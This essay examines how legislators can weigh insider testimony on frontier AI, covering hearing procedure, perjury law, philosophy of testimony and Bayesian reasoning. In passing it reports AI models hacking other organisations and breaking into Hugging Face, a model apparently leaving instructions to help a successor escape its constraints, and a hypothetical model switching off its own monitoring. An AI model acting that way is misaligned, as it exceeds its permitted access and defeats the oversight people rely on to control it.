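# How legislators should weigh insider testimony about the risks and capabilities of frontier AI

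## Insiders, hearings and the kinds of claim they make

Legislatures learn much of what they know about the most capable AI systems from current and former employees of the companies that build them. On 4 June 2026, for example, four witnesses testified under oath before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. The first to speak was Sandra Joyce, vice president of Google Threat Intelligence, which tracks hackers on behalf of Google and its customers. She told the members that her team had recently found its first evidence of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Hendrix (2026) transcribed the session in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

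Joyce was probably as well placed as anyone to make that claim. But the members could not check it during the hearing, and her employer sells both AI and protection against hackers. Each legislator had to decide how far the statement should change their views and what action, if any, it could justify. The same problem comes up whenever an *insider* testifies, meaning someone with non-public knowledge of an AI developer from a current or former job. Some insiders warn about *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, including unreleased ones, while others offer reassurance about it or promote it. There is no good reason to hold the warnings to a different standard from the reassurances.

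### How a committee takes testimony

Most witnesses before the US Congress come by invitation, and an invitation has no legal force. In November 2025 the leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to testify on 17 December about a Chinese cyber-espionage campaign that his company had disclosed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Called to Testify in House on China-Backed Cyberattack* (2025). Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, turned down Senator Elizabeth Warren's invitation to a Senate hearing in June 2026, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress.

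A subpoena is a legal order to appear or hand over documents, and defying one from Congress is a crime called contempt of Congress. In practice the majority party decides whether to issue subpoenas and which hearings to hold, so when House Democrats wanted AI executives to testify in August 2026, they had to ask. The Office of Rep. Casar's *Letter to Speaker Johnson Requesting AI Hearings* (2026) urged the Republican Speaker to schedule open hearings after OpenAI and Anthropic announced that models under test had hacked other organisations. Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026) reports that House Democrats also sent OpenAI written questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. The letter set a deadline but, unlike a subpoena, could not compel OpenAI to answer.

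Witnesses normally file a written statement before the hearing, then summarise it aloud in about five minutes. The written version is longer and more careful, and if the witness represents a company, its lawyers have usually reviewed it. Members then take turns asking questions, typically for five minutes each, which leaves little time to follow up on a vague answer. Members use this time very differently. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi describes a House hearing of June 2025 at which one member opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and another got a real answer about the strategic surprises that automated AI research might bring.

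After the hearing, members can send "questions for the record", which the witness answers in writing, often weeks later. A member who wants a figure or a date is more likely to get it this way than in the room, because the witness cannot claim not to have it to hand. The committee eventually prints everything together. For example, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143* contains the prepared statement of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the remarks of the senators who questioned him.

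Whether witnesses take an oath depends on the committee's rules and its chair, and many hearings go ahead without one. At the June 2026 subcommittee hearing, the chair cited a committee rule and swore in all four witnesses.

Legislators also hear from insiders in private. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House committee staff a classified briefing on their newest models and what these meant for the security of critical infrastructure, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (Axios, 2026). *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for a bipartisan session that September with outside researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Other meetings are less formal. At an April 2026 roundtable described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026),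 the lawmakers mostly aired their own anxieties. In private, an insider can describe things that would be dangerous or unlawful to publish, but a rival expert, or a former colleague who remembers events differently, has no chance to object.

The *transcribed interview* falls between the two. Members or staff can question one witness privately for hours, and the committee may publish the transcript. Witnesses are not usually under oath, but Huang was when two House committees interviewed him for 12 hours on 1 December 2026. ABC News' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released* (2026) notes that he testified publicly before a Senate committee two days later.

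The interview's length did not guarantee answers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". The two chairmen were plainly building a case against Huang, so their choice of excerpts deserves some suspicion, but The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) also found him largely evasive.

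### What happens to a witness who lies

Two federal statutes can apply to witnesses who lie to Congress, and each carries up to five years in prison. Perjury, under section 1621 of the federal criminal code, applies to a witness under oath who wilfully states something material that he does not believe to be true. Section 1001, on false statements, requires no oath, so an unsworn witness can also be prosecuted for lying. It covers anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to the government, or conceals a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". But apart from administrative matters such as payroll, it covers statements to Congress only in an "investigation or review" under a committee's authority, and a defence lawyer could argue that a general hearing about AI policy is neither.

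Both offences depend on what the witness believed, so an honest mistake is not a crime, however large. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that an answer meant to mislead is not perjury if it is literally true; the questioner has to notice the evasion and follow up. Answering "I do not recall" is even safer for the witness, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the witness did remember.

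Congress cannot bring charges itself, so a committee refers the matter to the Justice Department, which seldom acts. In a 2007 law review article, *The Perjury Paradox*, the lawyer P. J. Meitl counted six convictions for perjury or related offences before Congress since the 1940s. There have been a few cases since. A jury acquitted the baseball pitcher Roger Clemens in 2012. Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 over a written statement to two intelligence committees, and a jury convicted the political adviser Roger Stone in 2019. Convictions are very rare given that thousands of people testify in every Congress. Prosecutors in these cases also had documents or other witnesses to contradict the defendant, so an insider who misdescribes an internal test that nobody else will see runs a much smaller risk.

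The United Kingdom relies on the criminal law even less. House of Commons select committees have had the power to put witnesses on oath since 1871, but they almost never use it. When the Public Accounts Committee swore in the tax authority's chief lawyer in 2011, the oath itself made news. A witness who lies when not under oath commits at most a contempt of Parliament, and the Commons last fined anybody in 1666, so a British witness mainly risks embarrassment.

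### Who testifies

Executives speak with their company's authority and can make commitments on its behalf. Altman is the best-known example. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, reported on his appearance of 8 May 2025, his first on Capitol Hill in two years. Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness* called the hearing the biggest in Congress on AI since Trump's return to office.

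Current staff usually know one area better than their chief executive does, but they too represent the employer. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, gave a statement to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. The statement introduces Anthropic as the world's fourth most valuable private company before making any argument about China (Chhabra, 2025, in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

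Former staff no longer answer to the company, though they may still have legal or financial ties to it. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, testified at the Senate's "Insiders' Perspectives" hearing in September 2024. Hendrix (2024) transcribed the hearing in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*.

Board members oversee management and see what management brings to them. Helen Toner, who appeared at the same hearing, sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, according to her later statement to a House subcommittee, CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*. The witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) gives only her post at a Georgetown University research centre, so a member who went by job title alone would have taken her for an academic.

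*Outside evaluators* are people or organisations that get some access to a developer's models, records or staff to test claims, but they are not insiders because the developer does not employ them. The heads of two such organisations, Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, are on the witness list for the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026).

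Some witnesses don't fit neatly into these categories. Chris Meserole, who testified beside Joyce, runs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it seems sensible to treat him much like an industry executive. Huang's company supplies the chips that AI developers use, so he may know a great deal about their hardware but fairly little about how their models behave. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now heads his own research group. In such cases, it helps to ask in which job the witness learned what he is reporting, whatever his current title.

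### Five kinds of claim

Most insiders make several kinds of claim in five minutes of testimony, so a legislator who accepts or rejects it as a whole will get some of them wrong.

An *event witnessed* is something the witness saw or took part in. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the New York City Council in October 2026 that he had sent the lab's chief 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures for a Pentagon deal, and that Google signed while two policy executives had yet to act on them (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). Emails could confirm or refute most of that. At the same hearing, Kokotajlo described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was also an event, but he was relying on OpenAI's own disclosure, and his past employment there adds little to it. Joyce's report about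 the criminals falls in between, because she was speaking for a team and did not say who had found what.

A *result measured* comes from a procedure that someone else could in principle repeat. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, told the June 2026 hearing that 13% of the code changes AI agents generated in his company's data contained vulnerabilities. He also cited academic benchmarks on which even the best models introduced vulnerabilities about a third of the time. The two figures need not conflict, because they may well count different things in different code, but a legislator who remembers only one will overestimate what she has learned. Numbers can be among the hardest parts of testimony to interpret without the procedure behind them, even though they sound like the firmest.

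In a *judgement of a company's conduct*, the witness applies a standard to what the company did. Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York council that the labs approach AI with a habit of breaking things and fixing them later, which suits a photo-sharing app. Joyce made the same kind of claim in her company's favour when she said that Google's approach must be "bold and responsible" and described two decades of building security into its products. Two honest people can agree on what a company did and still disagree about whether it was reckless, because they disagree about how much care the work demands.

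A *forecast* is a claim about the future. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three" but, as reported, gave no date. Joyce expected that attackers may have the initiative "in the short term". She gave no probability and only a vague date, so it would be hard to say afterwards that she had been wrong.

The last kind is the *policy recommendation*, a claim about what the legislature should do. Meserole began by saying that he had not come to advocate particular policies, but within five minutes he had asked for clear guidance on antitrust and export controls and for more investment in measuring AI. He also said that any serious effort to protect critical infrastructure must address adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs against the terms of the stronger model's developer. I don't think this was underhand, because it is hard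 to describe a problem at any length without implying a remedy.

Legislators still need to weigh the recommendation separately, because it depends on values and on a view of how government works, and working at an AI company doesn't give anyone special knowledge of either.

A single sentence can make more than one kind of claim. Kokotajlo told the council that the field's ability to notice misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend, is already poor and will soon get much worse. Test results could support the claim that this ability is already poor. The claim that it will get much worse is a forecast and needs separate support. A similar distinction matters in criminal law, because a prosecutor may be able to prove that a witness lied about a meeting or a test score but can hardly ever prove that he did not believe his own prediction.

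### Hearings with insiders, May 2023 to December 2026

Several AI hearings at the end of 2026 had no frontier developer at the witness table. The House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026), on 1 December, lists the mathematician Terence Tao and three heads or founders of other organisations. A day later came the House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026); the witnesses quoted by White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, came from policy groups and a security company. The witness list for 10 December in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* has no developer on it either. The main sessions that did include insiders, along with two entries for evaluators and a chip supplier, are these:

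- 16 May 2023: Senate Judiciary subcommittee; Sam Altman (OpenAI).
- 25 July 2023: Senate Judiciary subcommittee; Dario Amodei (Anthropic).
- 12 September 2023: Senate Judiciary subcommittee; Brad Smith (Microsoft).
- 19 September 2023: Senate Intelligence Committee; Yann LeCun (Meta).
- 17 September 2024: Senate Judiciary subcommittee; Helen Toner (formerly OpenAI's board), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google).
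- 7 May 2025: House Judiciary subcommittee; Helen Toner.
- 8 May 2025: Senate Commerce Committee; Sam Altman (OpenAI), Brad Smith (Microsoft).
- 25 June 2025: House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party; Jack Clark (Anthropic).
- 2 December 2025: Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee; Tarun Chhabra (Anthropic).
- 17 December 2025: House Homeland Security subcommittees; Logan Graham (Anthropic).
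- 4 June 2026: House Homeland Security subcommittee; Sandra Joyce (Google), with Chris Meserole (Frontier Model Forum).
- 30 September 2026: Senate Homeland Security subcommittee; outside evaluators Chris Painter (METR) and Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research).
- 5 October 2026: New York City Council; Jacob Coxon (formerly OpenAI and Anthropic), Daniel Kokotajlo (formerly OpenAI), Alex Turner (formerly Google DeepMind).
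- 1 and 3 December 2026: House interview, then public Senate testimony; Jensen Huang (Nvidia, a chip supplier).

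## When a listener may believe a speaker, and how a layperson can choose between experts

Philosophers use the word *testimony* for any statement, sworn or not, that someone offers as true for others to believe. People depend on it for most of what they know. A senator who has never visited a data centre believes that OpenAI trains its models in data centres because other people have told her so, and her belief is more than a guess. Philosophers disagree about what she needs to know about a speaker before she may believe him.

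### Whether trust has to be earned

The dispute is easiest to follow as a clash between three claims. Each looks plausible, but they cannot all be true:

1. People often have good grounds for a belief that rests only on someone's word.
2. A listener has good grounds only if her own experience shows that such speakers are reliable.
3. Nobody has personally checked enough reports to have experience of that kind.

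In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that we believe witnesses because experience has shown us that their reports usually match the facts. He used the same reasoning against reports of miracles. *Expertise and public policy* (Thomas and Buckmaster, 2013), an Australian Parliamentary Library guide to expert advice, quotes his grounds for suspecting a witness. They include contradiction by other witnesses, doubtful character, a stake in the claim, and a delivery that is either hesitant or too vehement.

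Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, denied that trust needs evidence. In his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he described natural dispositions to tell the truth and to believe what others tell us. If trust came from experience, he argued, it would be weakest in small children and grow with age, but children believe nearly everything and learn suspicion later. This is a good point about how trust begins, but it does not show that the trust is reasonable, since children might simply be gullible.

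C. A. J. Coady gave a stronger argument in a 1973 paper and later in his book *Testimony* (1992). Hume appealed to "our" observation that reports match facts. If "our" means humankind's, we know about nearly all of those observations through testimony, so the argument is circular. If it means each person's own, the observations are far too few to support his conclusion. Most people have never seen a baby born or checked a map against a coastline. Coady concluded that we may believe a speaker without first collecting evidence about him, unless we have reason for doubt.

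The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was not sure that Hume's position is so hopeless. When an adult talks about a cat, a small child can usually see the cat and see that the adult sees it too. So children may gather quite good evidence early on that people tend to talk about things they are in a position to know.

Elizabeth Fricker took a middle position in *Against Gullibility* (1994). She thought that listeners don't have to establish that testimony in general is reliable, but do have to judge whether a particular speaker is sincere and competent on the subject. They do this by monitoring the speaker, often without noticing. Evidence about one speaker is much easier to get than evidence about testimony in general.

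If a committee member had just heard Sandra Joyce's claim about criminals and the zero-day exploit, Hume would ask how often such reports from security companies have held up. Reid and Coady would let the member believe Joyce unless something seemed wrong, in which case the member should look into it. Elizabeth Fricker would first ask whether Joyce was competent to judge the finding and whether she had any motive to exaggerate it, though a job title and two questions might be enough to establish this.

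In practice, these recommendations differ less than the theories do. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with her eyes closed while a man nearby describes the passing traffic. She may be entitled to believe him by default, or only because such descriptions have usually been right. Either way, she should stop believing him once she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. A committee nearly always knows a witness's job and employer before he speaks, so it rarely has only a bare assertion to go on.

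### When the speaker has reasons to mislead

Coady's default works best where a speaker gains nothing from misleading anyone, such as a stranger giving directions. Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to such cases. He describes settings of "strategic expertise", which meet four conditions:

- One party knows much less than the other, and both are aware of it.
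- The gap exists because the other party is an expert.
- The expert's interests differ from the listener's.
- The difference gives the listener some reason not to trust the expert completely.

A hearing with an AI executive meets all four conditions, and so does a hearing with most of the industry's critics, who may have a research group to fund or a reputation to protect.

Defenders of default trust say that lying seldom benefits the liar, that liars lose their reputations, and that conversation would collapse if people did not mostly tell the truth. Guerrero replies that a salesman or a candidate speaks to get something from the listener, and can often do so with carefully chosen truths. An expert is more likely to know the answer, but the listener is less likely to notice an error or a lie. Guerrero concludes that an expert's bare word does not justify belief when the expert wants something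 from the listener. He also denies that it gives the listener knowledge, even when the expert is honest, because she could easily have believed a falsehood from someone who sounded the same.

Defenders of the default can reply that it always had an exception for reasons to doubt, and that a conflict of interest is such a reason. Guerrero more or less accepts this, but says that although the rule may survive, it will apply to far fewer cases than its defenders assume. He also suspects that people are in strategic settings most of the time, though he admits that nobody has good data on this.

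A motive to mislead usually affects some of a witness's claims much more than others, so I don't think a legislator needs to settle whether it removes the default of believing a speaker or only suspends it. An executive has little reason to lie about which team ran a safety test, but a strong reason to overstate how reassuring the result was. The legislator can provisionally take his word about the team and ask to see the result. She should do the same with a critic who has a strong reason to overstate how alarming the result was.

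### Two witnesses who disagree

Suppose a company's scientist testifies that tests found no sign of its new model deceiving the people who oversee it, and that the model is therefore safe to release. A former colleague testifies that the tests could not have detected such deception and that releasing the model would be reckless. Default trust does not help the member choose, because it would entitle her to believe each of them, and she cannot believe both. Goldman calls this the novice/two-expert problem. The novice cannot settle the question herself, so she has to work out which expert is more likely to be right.

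He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise ("meta-experts"), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Thomas and Buckmaster turn this list into questions for policy makers. They point out that courts have rules for handling expert evidence, while parliamentary committees have no formal system and mostly improvise.

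Arguments are hard for a novice to judge because many of their premises are *esoteric*, Goldman's word for statements that only an expert can check. He suggests that a novice can still learn something by watching the experts argue. If one rebuts every point and the other never replies, the first probably knows more. But a witness can rehearse rebuttals. The philosopher David Coady (cited by Thomas and Buckmaster, and not the Coady discussed above) adds that a real expert often has no answer to some piece of contrary evidence and will admit it.

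Thomas Grundmann's *Experts* describes a German television debate from January 2019 in which this cue misled people. The debate was about whether nitrogen oxides from diesel cars harm health at levels near the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, was quick and appealed to common sense, arguing that if such small amounts were toxic, smokers would die within months. His opponent, an epidemiologist, spoke awkwardly and cited study after study. The audience did not know whom to believe, although only the epidemiologist had researched the question.

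Arguments are even harder to use in hearings, because members usually question witnesses in turn and witnesses seldom question each other. Thomas and Buckmaster note that a round table lets a committee watch experts argue directly. In the example of the two witnesses, a member could ask the scientist to describe a kind of deception that his tests would have missed. She can probably tell whether he answered the question, even if she can't judge the answer.

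The number of experts who agree can mislead a layperson. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own word. The same can be true when agreement isn't automatic. If a second expert is 80% likely to agree with the first whether he is right or wrong, her agreement adds no evidence. It counts only if she is more likely to agree when he is right than when he is wrong.

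If all three former insiders at the New York City Council hearing had repeated OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, the council would still have had roughly one source for it. David Coady thinks philosophers overrate independence among sources. People who defer to an expert may be good at judging who deserves it, and climate scientists could not have measured a whole planet without relying on each other. That seems right, and researchers at an AI company depend on each other in the same way. But someone outside the company usually can't tell whether their deference is informed.

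Goldman trusts the number of experts who hold a view mainly when all or nearly all of them agree. Experts on frontier AI are far from such agreement on the largest question, whether people will keep control of much more capable systems. They agree much more on narrower questions, such as whether current models can help attackers, and a legislator can rely more on their agreement there.

Appraisals by meta-experts include degrees, licences and prizes, since other experts award them. These are of limited use for frontier AI because no licensing body certifies people to judge whether a model is dangerous, and a distinguished professor may never have seen an unreleased model. The people best able to appraise a company's researcher are often colleagues, who share his employer, or rivals. A committee can ask its own research staff for help, and Thomas and Buckmaster suggest that parliamentary librarians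 already act as meta-experts. The member still has to decide whether to trust the librarian, but this is an improvement because the librarian has no shares in the company.

Interests are easier to discover, and Goldman thinks a novice should prefer an unbiased expert to a biased one if she knows nothing else about them. He cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of company-funded ones. But Guerrero points out that disclosing interests helps little when every expert has one and everyone knows it, which is mostly true of insiders.

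The argumentation theorist Frank Zenker, whom Thomas and Buckmaster also discuss, goes further and argues that a listener who can assess an expert's argument has no need to mention the expert's interests, while one who cannot assess it has no way to show that those interests distorted anything. This seems too strict. A legislator can reasonably lower her confidence in a claim without proving that the speaker distorted it, and people who cannot check the argument need some other guide. Still, a witness's interests are a better reason to ask for records than to decide which witness is right.

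Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. Even when only an expert could make a prediction, anyone can check it once its date arrives. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do are often like this, and the field moves fast enough that many can be checked within a few years. However, a claim about how an unreleased model behaves inside the company may never become checkable in this way, and a forecast that AI will take over becomes checkable too late to be useful.

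Even a perfect record can mislead if people rely on it too early. In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang simulated a community of scientists who estimate a coin's bias by tossing it and can all see how well everyone has predicted so far. When the scientists moved their opinions towards those of the best performers, the community became less accurate than when each worked alone, because some had done well early by luck and their mistakes spread. Accuracy improved greatly when everyone waited until the 51st toss before listening to anyone. The model is very simple and contains no laypeople, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in AI research. But it suggests caution about a witness whose reputation rests on one or two early calls, especially if the experts who now agree with him started listening to him because of those calls.

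### Anderson's criteria for scientific witnesses

Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, starts from a worry about democracy. Policy has to rely on science that most citizens cannot assess, which might seem to leave them with no real say. Her answer is that they can still assess the scientists, and she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and an internet connection can do this for global warming. Her criteria fall into four groups:

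- **Expertise.** People with a doctorate in the field rank above those with less training or training in something else. Active researchers rank higher, and the field's recognised leaders highest.
- **Honesty.** Warning signs include undisclosed conflicts of interest, faked data, selective quotation, and misrepresenting what opponents say.
- **Epistemic responsibility.** This means answering to other experts. People fail at it if they avoid peer review, or keep repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it without replying to the refutation.
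- **Consensus.** The layperson should find out whether the trustworthy experts agree, and if so accept what they agree on.

These criteria suit climate science, which has university departments, an open literature and a strong consensus, but they fit frontier AI badly. Much of the important work in AI happens inside companies and never goes through peer review, so penalizing experts who avoid peer review would count against nearly every insider, including the honest ones. Ranking experts by their degrees would often put an outside academic above the engineer who ran the test. A former employee who refuses to hand over data may be hiding a weak case or keeping a promise of confidentiality.

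The point about refuted claims applies much better here. A committee's staff can look up what a witness said at earlier hearings, see who has contradicted it since, and ask him to respond. Without deciding who was right, they can notice that he has said the same thing three times and never mentioned the objection. A fair substitute for peer review would be to ask whether the company has let outside evaluators repeat its tests.

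### Whether the cues pick out the better expert

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that none of these cues can help a novice choose between experts in the way Goldman and Anderson want. He agrees that people use them and that they are often relevant. But he says they fail in the long-running disputes where a novice most needs them, because both sides can point to professors, prizes, fluent rebuttals and allies, and each accuses the other of bias.

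To break the tie, the novice has to answer harder questions, such as whether the experts who agree checked each other's work or are a clique, whether a government grant distorts research as much as a company's money does, and whether an old prediction came true. Levy argues that answering these takes knowledge of the field, which the novice lacks. He compares her to a physicist who announces that the epidemiologists are wrong. Philosophers call this *epistemic trespassing* and treat it as a reason to discount the trespasser's opinion. Levy says that if we should distrust an expert who rules on someone else's field, we should be even more distrustful of a novice who does so.

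In his view, people use the cues only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a contrarian institute will trust its fellows, just as someone who trusts universities will trust the professors they appoint. Both are checking credentials, and checking more carefully would not help the person who trusts the institute.

The dispute over AI looks at least as hard for a novice to judge as the one over climate. Critics can say that company researchers play down the dangers because they own shares in the companies, while the companies' defenders can say that the critics are a small circle who frighten one another. To judge which accusation is fairer, a legislator needs to know how the field works, and she would probably have to ask someone in it.

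Grundmann, who wrote before Levy, is more hopeful. He also gives little weight to fluency and credentials, but he thinks a layperson can ask who belongs to the relevant research community and what most of its members think. In the nitrogen oxide case, he says, a quick look at Wikipedia would have been enough. This works only for people who already trust Wikipedia and the scientists it cites, as Levy could point out, but most legislators do to some extent and can start from that trust. A bigger difficulty is that Grundmann trusts science because it is open and competitive and rewards independent judgement. A company's unpublished research is much less open, so his test helps less with claims that only insiders can make.

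In practice, legislators have to decide anyway. Thomas and Buckmaster accept that each of their questions has serious problems, but they think that using several together is more reliable than using one, and that an imperfect judgement about experts can still be much better than none. I find this only partly convincing. Combining questions helps if their answers mislead for different reasons, but a rich company can distort several answers at once by paying for a polished witness, a famous adviser and a supportive institute.

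I think the best reply is that a committee, unlike Levy's novice, can hire experts, demand documents and change what companies have to disclose. Levy wants to stop coaching novices and instead build institutions that make reliable sources easier to recognise, and few bodies are better placed to do that than a legislature. Guerrero proposes a public database of experts' credentials, their past successes and failures, and any evidence of dishonesty. A committee could question experts drawn from it at random, or poll a hundred of them to learn what experts think. Making sure that such a database was kept honestly would be difficult, but a committee could start with a file of its own witnesses' earlier statements.

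Levy's argument seems right about the largest questions. No member should decide whether humanity will keep control of AI by comparing two witnesses' CVs. The argument is much weaker for questions such as who ran a test, whether the witness had read the full results, and whether the company let anyone else repeat the test. Members can follow the answers without training in machine learning, and documents can often confirm them.

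### Believing a witness too little

This advice is meant to keep legislators from believing the wrong people, but they can also wrongly disbelieve a reliable speaker. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker, a different philosopher from Elizabeth Fricker, uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases where a listener's prejudice leads him to give a speaker less credence than he otherwise would. In the central cases, the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity, such as race, sex or class. One of her examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where an all-white jury refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a black man, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth. An honest mistake about a speaker's competence does not count, because prejudice didn't cause it.

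Suppose an engineer two years out of university tells a committee that she saw a model switch off its own monitoring during a test. A vice president with twenty years' experience replies that it was a glitch in the test software. Because he is senior, he is more likely to know whether other teams tried to reproduce the result, and experience helps in interpreting strange results. But if she ran the test and he read a summary, she is the better witness to what happened during it.

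A member may discount the engineer's testimony if she could not have known what she claims, or if he has some reason to doubt her honesty. He should not discount it merely because she looks young. He can check by imagining the same account from a man of fifty-five who had the same job and had seen the same logs. If he would believe the man more readily about what the logs contained, the reason is probably prejudice.

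People discounted junior staff to their own detriment at Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in 2018. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung were recent graduates when they saw problems with its tests. Shultz went to his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the company's board, but his grandfather believed the founder. Cheung later wrote to federal regulators, whose inspectors found failings that put patients in immediate danger. It is hard to say how much age influenced the grandfather's decision, so this may not be testimonial injustice in Miranda Fricker's sense, but he did trust an impressive chief executive over someone who had worked with the machines.

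Some of the cues philosophers recommend make this error more likely. Degrees, prizes and track records all take years to acquire, so a legislator who followed Anderson's ranking would place nearly every junior witness near the bottom. Guerrero warns that quick judgements based on dress and manner often reflect prejudices about age, class, race and sex.

Miranda Fricker proposes that listeners notice when prejudice may have lowered their trust and raise it again to compensate, but it is hard to know by how much. A member who overcorrects may believe the engineer because she is young and brave, though neither quality makes her explanation of the test more likely to be right.

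The philosopher José Medina has argued that too much trust in one speaker can also wrong another, because listeners judge credibility by comparison. At a hearing, if the members treat the vice president as the authority on everything, they will believe the engineer less, even though nobody has criticized her. They could avoid much of this by asking both witnesses what they saw firsthand and then asking the company for the logs.

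## How far one witness, or several, should move a belief

A committee member who has good reason to think a witness is honest and competent still has to decide how far to change her mind, since such people are often wrong. She can use probability theory to work this out once she has some figures. The figures below are invented, and no legislator will ever have exact ones, but they are worth working through because most people's intuitions about this are quite far off.

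### One witness whose error rate is known

The *prior* is the probability the member gives a claim before she hears the testimony, and the *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, connects the two. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 5% becomes 1 to 19:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

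The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong the testimony is as evidence. It is how many times as probable the witness's statement is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that a company's unreleased model is dangerous in a specific way, such as being able to shut down a power grid without human help. Suppose also that an engineer at the company has an 80% chance of reporting this danger if it is real and a 20% chance if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If the engineer reports the danger, the legislator's odds should rise from 1:19 to 4:19, or a probability of about 17%.

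Suppose a witness is right 80% of the time, about dangerous and safe models alike, and 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. He would warn correctly about 40 of the dangerous models and wrongly about 190 of the 950 safe ones, so only 40 of his 230 warnings, or about 17%, would be true.

The engineer's false alarms weaken his warning more than his missed dangers do. If he never missed a real danger but raised just as many false alarms, his warning would raise the member's estimate only to 21%. If he still missed one danger in five but raised a false alarm about only one safe model in a hundred, it would raise her estimate to 81%. So she learns more by asking how likely he would have been to give the same warning about a safe model than by asking how good he is at spotting dangerous ones.

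Reassurance works the same way. Suppose an executive would call the model safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 85% of the time if it were dangerous. Calling it safe would then lower the probability of danger only from 5% to about 4.5%, even if he were sincere. Declining to call it safe would raise the probability from 5% to about 14%.

Two members who agree on how reliable a witness is can still reach very different estimates if they started with different ones. After the engineer's warning, a member who started at 30% should move to 63%, while a colleague who started at 5% should move to 17%. Neither has made a mistake, and to settle the difference they would have to discuss the reasons for their starting estimates. However, as *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) points out, no number of witnesses can move a member who starts at exactly zero.

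A second engineer with the same error rates, who reached his view independently, multiplies the odds again, to 16 to 19, or about 46%. A third such engineer raises them to 64 to 19, or about 77%. But if the second and third only repeat what the first told them, like the followers of Goldman's guru, their likelihood ratio is 1, and the member should stay at 17%.

### One witness whose reliability is unknown

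A member rarely knows how often a witness is wrong, but the testimony itself may offer a clue. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a simple model of this. A witness is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and gives an answer that doesn't depend on the truth. The listener doesn't know which kind of witness she is hearing, so when he speaks she has to revise both her belief about the claim and her belief about his reliability.

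Take the same 5% prior, give the witness even odds of being reliable, and let an unreliable witness say "yes, danger" half the time. Now imagine 2,000 such hearings:

- In 1,000 of them the witness is reliable. He warns in the 50 where the danger is real.
- In the other 1,000 he is unreliable. He warns in 500, and in 25 of those the danger happens to be real.

That makes 550 warnings. The danger is real in 75 of them (about 14%), and the witness is reliable in 50 (about 9%). So the warning nearly triples the probability of danger and cuts the member's trust in the witness from 50% to 9%.

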